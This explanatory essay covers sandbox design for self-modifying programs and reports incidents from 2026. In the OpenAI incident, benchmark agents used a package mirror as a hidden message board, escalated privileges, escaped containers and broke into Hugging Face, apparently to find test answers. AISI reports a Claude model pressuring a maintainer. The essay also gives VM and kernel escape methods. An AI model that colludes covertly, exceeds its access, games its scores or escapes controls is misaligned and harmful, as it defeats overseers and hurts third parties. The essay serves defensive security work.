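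The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that each require an agent to turn a given software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran the models without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests, because it wanted to measure their full ability. According to the company's first statement, quoted in ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, the agents could use the network only to install software packages through an internal service.

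That service was Artifactory, a JFrog product. It downloaded packages from the internet, kept copies and passed them to the sandboxes, so it had the internet connection that the sandboxes lacked. Many sandboxes shared Artifactory, often with the same login.

Agents had been misusing Artifactory since the spring. On May 8, an agent in training needed files for a spreadsheet task from Google Drive, which it could not reach. It tried and failed to make Artifactory fetch them, but found that it could leave a file there. On May 12, another agent left a note in Artifactory asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the service as a message board. SC Media's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) reports that in one case the agent could not finish its task because OpenAI's staff had forgotten to upload a file.

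OpenAI had several chances to stop this before the attack on Hugging Face. The table sets out the warnings in its technical report.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | Agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission | Both continued in June |
| June 27 | Agents scanning the internal network, and using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other systems | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
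| July 5 | Agents with administrator rights over Artifactory, discovered after heavy use had crashed it | OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 19 | Unusual account activity linked to Artifactory | OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests |

OpenAI's response to the July 5 alert was serious but narrow. It blocked the flaw the agents had used, reported it to JFrog and stopped giving new research runs the shared login. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how significant the message board was. At 00:06 UTC on July 8, agents reached an outside website through the rebuilt Artifactory, and they set up a new message board that day.

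### The break-in at Hugging Face

Two METR employees and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the new board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than five days. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

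On July 10, one agent found login credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them to the board. On July 11, agents uploaded malicious datasets that made Hugging Face's servers reveal private files and then run the agents' commands. By July 12, they had administrator-level access to one of the company's server clusters. They ran code on 41 of its data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories before Hugging Face shut them out on July 13. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* reconstructs 17,613 actions by the attackers.

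The agents were trying to cheat on their tests. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's conclusion that they expected to find the benchmark's solutions at Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues think most of the agents were more interested in learning how the scorer worked. Their finding is less certain than the message count, because the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 long transcripts.

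Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) reported no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* reports that the company later said the only customer content the agents had accessed was ExploitGym solutions in five datasets. OpenAI's August report also lists private files from CyberGym, a similar benchmark.

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, neither it nor OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible. After the alert on July 19, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned of its role when it heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled the credentials. OpenAI announced its role on July 21, 13 days after its agents reached the internet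 through the rebuilt service.

### Did the sandbox itself break?

Each agent's container ran inside a virtual machine, and some of the containers failed. On July 9, two agents separately became root in the virtual machines around their containers. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had broken out of their containers. OpenAI's report does not describe any agent breaking out of the virtual machine around its own sandbox.

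But these escapes did not give the agents internet access. When one of the two agents tried to connect directly from its virtual machine, OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. The agent got through only by exploiting Artifactory, as other agents had done the day before, and that route would have been open even if the container had no flaws.

On July 19, the container running Artifactory also failed. Agents used a publicly known flaw in the host's kernel to become root on the host, then moved into other parts of OpenAI's systems. Operators should therefore isolate the services a program uses as carefully as the program itself, and patch the hosts of those services as quickly as the program's own host.

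### Why this matters for self-modifying programs

These were ordinary agents attempting a benchmark, not programs rewriting their own code. The permitted connection to Artifactory would have been just as dangerous with a program that never changed. Self-modification adds more attempts and selection among the resulting versions.

During training, OpenAI's agents sometimes finished a task by probing or exploiting the systems around them, and they were rewarded for it. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack and found that this behavior became more common as training went on. Selecting versions of a self-modifying program by score can also make this behavior more common.

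Difficult tasks also push programs toward such routes. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests, and some of those are probably impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A self-modifying program can also make the next generation's tasks impossible by deleting a library that generation needs.

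### What a permitted service adds

Each service that a sandbox can contact has its own flaws and connections. Suppose a generation may contact only three programs: a package server, a relay for model calls and a database for results. The package server can reach the internet, the relay holds a paid API key, and the database holds other generations' scores. Even if the firewall correctly blocks every other connection, a flaw in any of these programs could give the generation access to something the firewall was supposed to keep from it.

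An operator therefore has to check what each service can reach, as well as the sandbox. Blocking a service's outgoing connections helps, and the block should be enforced outside the service so that somebody who takes the service over cannot remove it. A relay needs internet access, but only to the model provider.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute left internet access on during a test of Claude Mythos 5. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. It did not have to break any service to do this, because open internet access makes everyone online a possible target. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that no harm resulted. When the researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often. Newer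 Claude models attacked less. The test ran with safeguards against hacking turned off, so it doesn't show how often the model would do this in normal use.

### Package mirrors

A package mirror is an internal copy of a public software collection, from which a sandboxed program can download files without direct internet access. Many mirrors, including Artifactory, fetch missing packages on request, so the program can still cause the mirror to contact the internet. A flaw in how the mirror handles these requests may also let the program choose where the mirror connects.

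Most self-modifying programs don't need a live mirror. The operator can install the usual libraries in the container's image before the run and leave the network off. If a generation needs another library, it can send a request to a person, as in DARWIN. The controller should then build the new image in a separate sandbox, since installing a package can run code that the package contains.

For programs that must install packages while they run, a mirror with a fixed set of files and no internet connection is safer. A generation that took over such a mirror could still tamper with the packages that others install. OpenAI's agents tried something close to this when they got Artifactory to store a malicious container image under the name of a trusted one, although OpenAI found no evidence that any other run had used it. Giving each generation its own read-only copy of the files would prevent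 this tampering.

Updates matter too, but they would not have been enough here because the agents found flaws nobody had reported. JFrog has since worked with OpenAI on fixes. According to Willison, the release notes for Artifactory 7.161.15 list eight vulnerabilities from this work.

### Shared storage

OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but one agent could write to Artifactory and another could read what it wrote. The permissions they needed to install packages were enough for this. After the rebuild, the agents put messages in folder names, so even a service that refuses uploads can carry information if one user's requests leave traces that others can see.

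In a self-modification loop, a channel like this makes the scores unreliable as well as weakening the isolation. Suppose the controller tests ten generations at once, and they share a package cache. If one generation solves a task and leaves the answer in the cache, the other nine may copy it. The scores then look like ten independent successes, and the controller may choose parents that cannot solve the task on their own.

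Shared storage also lets other programs reuse an escape after the program that found it has been stopped. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's cache before being stopped. The new agents used these to gain administrator access without repeating the original break-in.

The controller can prevent most of this by giving each generation an empty output folder and a private cache, and deleting the cache afterwards. It should be the only program that moves anything from one generation to the next. It can then record what it passes on, which OpenAI could not do with a message board it hadn't planned. If the controller finds a channel it did not create, deleting the messages isn't enough, because agents had a new board running within three days after OpenAI's rebuild erased the first.

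### Credentials

A login that many sandboxes share is more useful to an attacker than one that works for a single run. OpenAI's agents started with a shared Artifactory login meant for ordinary users, and a flaw in the service let them use it to gain administrator rights. An operator can limit the damage by giving each generation its own login, which allows only what that generation needs and expires when the run ends. Separate logins would have made it easier to see which run was responsible and to cut off that run alone, though they would not have fixed the flaw in Artifactory.

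The operator cannot do anything about credentials that other people have leaked. The 14 Hugging Face logins were already public, and the agents could use them as soon as they had internet access. An accidental internet connection therefore also gives a program access to accounts whose owners do not know the experiment exists.

Keeping keys outside the sandbox is still good practice, but it moves the risk to the software that holds them. If a program that adds keys to requests, such as Docker Sandboxes or a researcher's own relay, adds one to the wrong request, the result can be as serious as leaving the key in the container. Operators should update this software promptly and put a low spending limit on every key it holds.

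### What OpenAI changed

On July 20, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym and cut off all outgoing network access from its research sandboxes. It required every research workload on that system to run in a microVM and removed Artifactory from the system.

The longer-term design assumes that an individual sandbox or service will sometimes fail. High-risk code has to run in a virtual machine behind two sets of network controls, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster. It may not reach the internet directly or through another service, except for a cached web service that some tasks need. That exception is sensible if the tasks need it, but the web service is another permitted service and needs the same scrutiny that Artifactory should have had.

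OpenAI has also expanded its use of AI monitors that read its models' reasoning and actions. If responders can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI made this judgment after it knew what to look for.

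### Bad security or agents that security can't hold?

Some security specialists regard the incident as an ordinary engineering failure. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, argues that OpenAI used a sandbox that wasn't designed for hostile code to run models trained to find flaws, and gave all of them access to a shared component with a network connection. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly argues that the attacker's speed and independence are new, but the methods and remedies are not.

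Strong evidence supports this explanation of what happened in July. OpenAI's own report describes a shared login, a shared service with an internet connection, a kernel with a publicly known flaw, and a decision to let a test continue after an alert had exposed the message board. Stopping the tests on June 27 and closing the route through Artifactory would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and neither step required a new idea in computer security.

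It is harder to show that a well-built sandbox would have held. The agents found several previously unknown flaws in a widely used commercial product, and some agents also escaped their containers. When OpenAI closed one route, agents found another within days. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* describes agents' ability to combine several flaws into one route as much more surprising than the existence of such routes. A service that looks well configured today may not be safe from a model that is better at finding flaws.

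The opposing view is that better security will not be enough if models become more capable and are still willing to attack. OpenAI comes close to this position in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, where it says it first saw the break-in mainly as a security issue and later concluded that the models had turned to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Hugging Face's Clément Delangue calls the break-in the first cyberattack by autonomous agents and wants an industry-wide response, according to Jacobs in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*. Both companies have reasons to prefer this account, since it makes OpenAI's mistakes look less avoidable and supports Delangue's request that OpenAI provide $100 million worth of computing power for security research.

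Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Many recognized that it was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered telling a human, and none did. OpenAI reports that the tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the same kind of test used the instructions and scaffold from its public products. This result is preliminary and comes from the company's own test, but it suggests that changing what agents try to do can prevent attacks that a sandbox would otherwise have to stop.

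The incident with OpenAI's agents is good evidence against trusting a permitted service merely because it is internal. It is much weaker evidence about a program that runs in a separate virtual machine with no network connection, because the agents had a connection to a complex service that could reach the internet. Nobody has published a comparable test of the same models in a sandbox without such a connection.

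## Do gVisor and virtual machines solve the problem?

An ordinary container lets a generation call the host's kernel directly, so a single flaw like GhostLock can be enough for an escape. gVisor and virtual machines put a second kernel between the generation and the host's kernel. Escaping either usually takes more than one flaw, though in 2026 researchers found flaws that let code in a virtual machine attack the host directly.

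### One system call in three designs

When a generation saves a new version of its source code, Python makes a system call to write the text to a file. In an ordinary container, Docker's filter permits the call, and the host's kernel runs its file-system code to carry it out. If the file-system code has a serious flaw, the generation may be able to take over the host through that flaw alone.

gVisor, an open-source project from Google, has a substitute kernel called the Sentry, which runs as an ordinary program. gVisor intercepts the call, and the Sentry does the work that the host's kernel would have done. According to shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026), the Sentry reimplements around 200 of Linux's roughly 340 system calls and needs only about 70 of the host's. For files on the host, it relies on another program, the Gofer.

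To escape gVisor, a generation would have to take over the Sentry through a flaw in it, then find a way out using the few calls the Sentry can make to the host. The Sentry has had security flaws, but it is far smaller than the Linux kernel and is written in Go, which prevents many common memory errors.

Programs can reach the GhostLock kernel flaw through ordinary threading calls. In gVisor, the Sentry would handle those calls with its own code, which is separate from the faulty code in Linux. However, the Sentry uses the host's threading calls to coordinate its own threads, so a generation that had already taken over the Sentry might still reach the flaw.

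In a microVM, the guest kernel, a complete Linux kernel inside the virtual machine, handles the call. It writes the text to a virtual disk. A program on the host, the virtual machine monitor, emulates that disk and stores the data in an ordinary file. Firecracker is a monitor that Amazon designed to run thousands of small, short-lived programs on one server. KVM, part of the host's Linux kernel, uses the processor's virtualization hardware to keep the guest out of the host's memory.

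A flaw in the guest kernel gives the generation control of the guest only. To reach the host, it also needs a flaw in the monitor, the processor, KVM, or the host code that handles the guest's disk and network traffic. If it already runs as root in the guest, it may not need the guest kernel flaw, so running the generation under an ordinary account is still worthwhile inside a virtual machine.

WebAssembly, a format for portable programs, is closer to the simulated computer in Tierra. A WebAssembly program can't make system calls and can only use functions that the software running it provides. Python and some large libraries, such as NumPy, run in WebAssembly, so it might suit a program that only rewrites its own Python code. But a coding agent that installs packages and runs other people's test suites needs something much closer to a full Linux system.

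### What the extra isolation costs

Start-up time is rarely a good reason to avoid a microVM. Amazon designed Firecracker to start the guest's first program within 125 milliseconds and to use at most about 5 MB of memory per microVM beyond the guest's own. 125 milliseconds is about 0.02% of a ten-minute run. A guest with a larger kernel and many services takes longer to start.

The controller can also start a microVM once, install the libraries, save the VM's complete state and restore a copy for each generation. Restoring a copy takes milliseconds, according to shayon.dev. The saved state includes running programs, which LXD's container snapshots don't reliably capture.

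gVisor adds work to every system call. A generation that mostly does arithmetic or waits for a language model loses little time, while one that reads and writes thousands of small files can become much slower. Dartmouth's *Securing Agentic Workflows* makes a similar point about virtual machines, whose overhead is usually modest compared with the cost of the model calls.

Compatibility is a bigger concern with gVisor, because software written for Linux may depend on details that the Sentry doesn't reproduce. *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026) compared gVisor with ordinary containers on 74,379 programming test cases. The table gives the share that passed across all ten sets of cases combined and in three of those sets.

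| Test cases | Number | Ordinary container | gVisor before fixes | gVisor after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 74,379 | 86.78% | 85.18% | 86.91% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 100% | 99.60% | 100% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 89 | 100% | 94.38% | 97.75% |
| Multi-SWE-RL | 7,046 | 27.73% | 20.49% | 26.81% |

The overall gap almost disappeared after the fixes. The low rates for Multi-SWE-RL come mainly from Tencent's unfinished testing set-up, which affected both kinds of sandbox. These figures come from a company that could study its failures and correct gVisor's code, so someone running different software in gVisor may see a larger gap at first.

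The failures clustered in a few projects, which could distort scores in a self-modification loop. If a generation switched to a library that gVisor handled badly, its score would fall even if the change was an improvement. Tan and colleagues also found tests that failed because gVisor changed the timing of events, and fixing gVisor would not make all of those tests pass. Before a long run, an operator can run the benchmark's reference solutions in both kinds of sandbox and leave out tasks that fail only in gVisor.

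One of the bugs made the terminal program tmux use 96.6% of a processor core in gVisor while nearly idle, compared with practically 0% in an ordinary container. In a container limited to two CPUs, tmux would have taken nearly half of the generation's processor time.

The choice can also depend on hardware. Firecracker does not support direct access to graphics processors, which a system like DARWIN needs to train models, though other monitors such as Cloud Hypervisor do. Tencent chose gVisor partly because it runs inside ordinary rented virtual machines, whereas Tan and colleagues write that microVMs need a physical machine. A microVM can run inside another virtual machine if the cloud provider allows it, but this weakens security.

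### Who uses them

OpenAI was already using gVisor in 2021 to run programs its original Codex model wrote. Anthropic uses it for code that Claude runs in the claude.ai chat service, where each session gets a temporary file system on isolated servers. Tencent runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train agents.

Docker uses microVMs for its own agent product, Docker Sandboxes. Its president, Mark Cavage, says in TechTarget's *NanoClaw AI agents find a home in Docker Sandboxes* that "agents break the container model" because they immediately start installing packages and changing files. An ordinary container can handle that, so a better reason to use microVMs is that containers share the host's kernel. InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026) describes a hosted version that also uses microVMs.

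Containers can still be useful inside a microVM. NanoClaw, an open-source system for running AI assistants, keeps its agents in containers and can run the whole set-up inside a Docker Sandbox, which is a microVM. The containers separate the agents from one another, and the microVM protects the host computer if an agent escapes its container.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on autonomous agents on August 20, 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* describes the advice's four levels of isolation, which range from running an agent alongside other work with no isolation to giving it dedicated hardware. The NCSC encourages operators to use several layers and check their configuration regularly, because agents might find flaws in the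 controls. It considers a disconnected environment with tools downloaded in advance the most robust choice for especially risky work. Dartmouth's advice is more specific about the kernel and recommends a virtual machine for any agent.

### The Claude Cowork escape

In July 2026, SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* reported that Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an AI agent for office work, could break out of a virtual machine on a Mac. The findings, which reached SC Media UK via TechRadar, came from researchers at Accomplish AI, who disclosed them on July 23. The researchers were trying to make the agent escape and succeeded with one short message.

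Despite the word "escape" in its title, The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* describes an attack through a shared folder rather than a break in the virtual machine's boundary. Cowork had connected the Mac's file system to the virtual machine as a writable folder that only the guest's root account was supposed to reach. The agent used a flaw in the guest's Linux kernel, CVE-2026-46331, to become root there. It could then open any file available to the person logged in to the Mac. Techzine notes that the researchers named the attack "SharedRoot".

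The escape needed one kernel flaw and one bad setting, but no flaw in the hypervisor. Kernel developers had fixed CVE-2026-46331 in mid-June, and Anthropic moved Cowork to its own servers by default. Updating the guest closes that route to root, but any later flaw that gives root in the guest would expose the same files. A safer design shares only the folder that the task needs, so that root in the guest doesn't give access to the host's other files.

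### Januscape

Januscape (CVE-2026-53359) is a flaw in KVM itself, which Hyunwoo Kim disclosed on July 6, 2026. The kernel could keep using memory after releasing it, which let a guest corrupt the host kernel's records. The flaw had been there for about 16 years. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the public demonstration only crashes the host, while Kim says a second, unreleased exploit takes it over completely. Kim had submitted the exploit to kvmCTF, Google's program for finding KVM flaws.

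According to the University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw*, the attack requires the attacker to be root in the guest and the host to offer that guest nested virtualization, the ability to run virtual machines inside itself. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted by SC Media, says most ordinary virtual machines never use the faulty code, which is partly why few people had reviewed it. *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available* (Arnold, 2026) lists every Ubuntu release as affected on Intel and AMD processors.

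A patch is available, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53359* recommends turning off nested virtualization as temporary protection. A generation of a self-modifying program almost never needs to start its own virtual machines, so an operator can leave the feature off permanently.

An operator who runs microVMs inside a rented virtual machine can't turn off nested virtualization, because the microVMs depend on it. If a generation of the program escaped from its microVM and became root in the rented machine, it would have both the root access and the nested virtualization that Januscape requires to attack an unpatched host. gVisor in its default mode doesn't need nested virtualization, so it is the simpler choice on a rented machine.

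### PwnEscape

PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999) was a flaw in the host kernel's networking code, which handles the packets that guests send, and not in KVM or Firecracker. The kernel checked a packet and still relied on the result after a later step had changed the packet. Paulos Yibelo of pwn.ai found the flaw during a sandbox security challenge held by the cloud company Vercel. iTnews reports that Yibelo went on to run code as root on a host from inside a Firecracker microVM.

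The demonstration ran Firecracker as root and without its jailer, a companion program that gives Firecracker few privileges and confines it with namespaces and a system-call filter. Production systems are supposed to use the jailer, which would have limited what an attacker could do after taking over Firecracker. However, Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape* reports that Yibelo's team could also change selected parts of the host kernel's memory. Because that kernel enforces the jailer's restrictions, an attacker might have been able to get past them, but the demonstration doesn't show whether this would have worked.

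Amazon Web Services said its EC2, Lambda and Fargate services were not affected. People who run their own KVM hosts have to update the host's kernel and restart, because no change inside a guest fixes the flaw. The main Linux kernel received the fix on October 14. Amazon Linux, Debian and Proxmox had released corrected kernels by the end of the month, but Ubuntu and SUSE were still working on theirs. Cybernews knew of no confirmed attacks.

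A microVM without a network interface can't send the packets that PwnEscape requires. If the generation needs to call a language model, Firecracker can connect it to a relay on the host through a simpler channel that doesn't use the host's network code. The channel and the relay can have flaws too, but they expose much less of the host.

The flaws needed to escape a microVM now look less rare than they did in February, when shayon.dev called them "rare and highly prized". Nobell notes that Kim disclosed another KVM escape, for ARM processors, in June, a month before Januscape. PwnEscape followed in October. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reasoning in that research, for less than $700 in model fees. Another specialist, starting from a hint, rediscovered the flaw in under two hours with an AI assistant. The fees exclude the researchers' time, and a hint makes the search much easier, but a virtual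 machine's host now needs updates as promptly as a container's does.

A virtual machine is still a stronger barrier than a container. Januscape and PwnEscape each depend on a feature that the operator can usually do without, whereas GhostLock needed only calls that nearly every program makes. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from containers, but the company's report describes no escape from the virtual machines around their sandboxes.

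### Which layers fail together

Adding a layer helps most if no single flaw can break both it and the layer already there. Suppose that $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the chances that a generation finds a way through each of two layers separately, and $q$ is the chance that it finds one flaw that defeats both. If these events are independent, the chance of an escape is

$$P = q + (1-q)\,p_1 p_2.$$

If, for example, two layers each have a 5% chance of failing separately and share no flaw, the chance of an escape is 0.25%. A 1% chance of a shared flaw that defeats both raises it fivefold, to about 1.25%. If the same flaw also defeats a third layer, which has its own 5% chance of failing separately, adding that layer lowers the total only to about 1.01%. Removing the shared flaw would lower it to 0.25% with just two layers.

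The table applies this to some common combinations.

| Combination | What could defeat both layers |
|---|---|
| Docker's system-call filter and account mapping | A host kernel flaw in a permitted call, such as GhostLock |
| Firecracker and its jailer | A flaw that gives control of the host kernel's memory |
| A microVM inside a rented virtual machine | A KVM flaw, if both levels use KVM |
| A container inside a microVM | A host flaw that code in the container can reach through the guest's devices |
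| gVisor inside a virtual machine | Probably no single kernel flaw, since the Sentry and KVM have little code in common |
| Any of these with a writable host folder | The folder itself, if the host runs files from it |

A container inside a microVM is a good combination even though both usually depend on Linux. The guest and the host may run the same kernel version, with the same flaws, but the self-modifying program can call only the guest's kernel directly. A flaw that lets it escape the container will usually not work against the host. The controller still has to stay outside the microVM.

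gVisor inside a virtual machine has even less in common between its layers. The generation would have to take over the Sentry, possibly exploit the guest's kernel, and then get past the virtual machine. gVisor also has its own networking code, so a generation would probably have to break the Sentry before it could try something like PwnEscape. The exception is gVisor's optional KVM mode, which needs nested virtualization when it runs inside a virtual machine.

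Even layers that share no code are not fully independent if the same model attacks them. A model that can find an unknown flaw in the Sentry is also more likely than most to find one in KVM, and it can keep trying. The product $p_1 p_2$ therefore underestimates the risk from a capable model, though it is reasonable for accidental faults, which are very unlikely to get through even one of these layers.

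### Permitted services and false scores

Stronger isolation would not have closed the route that OpenAI's agents took through Artifactory, or stopped the model in AISI's July incident, which already had internet access. Any of these designs therefore also needs network limits. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests the company's systems for weaknesses, considers it mandatory to block agents from connecting to anything except known, trusted destinations. According to shayon.dev, code with unrestricted internet access can send out every secret it can read, even from behind a hardware boundary.

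A second kernel also does nothing about false scores or inherited faults, which only better tests and reviews can catch.
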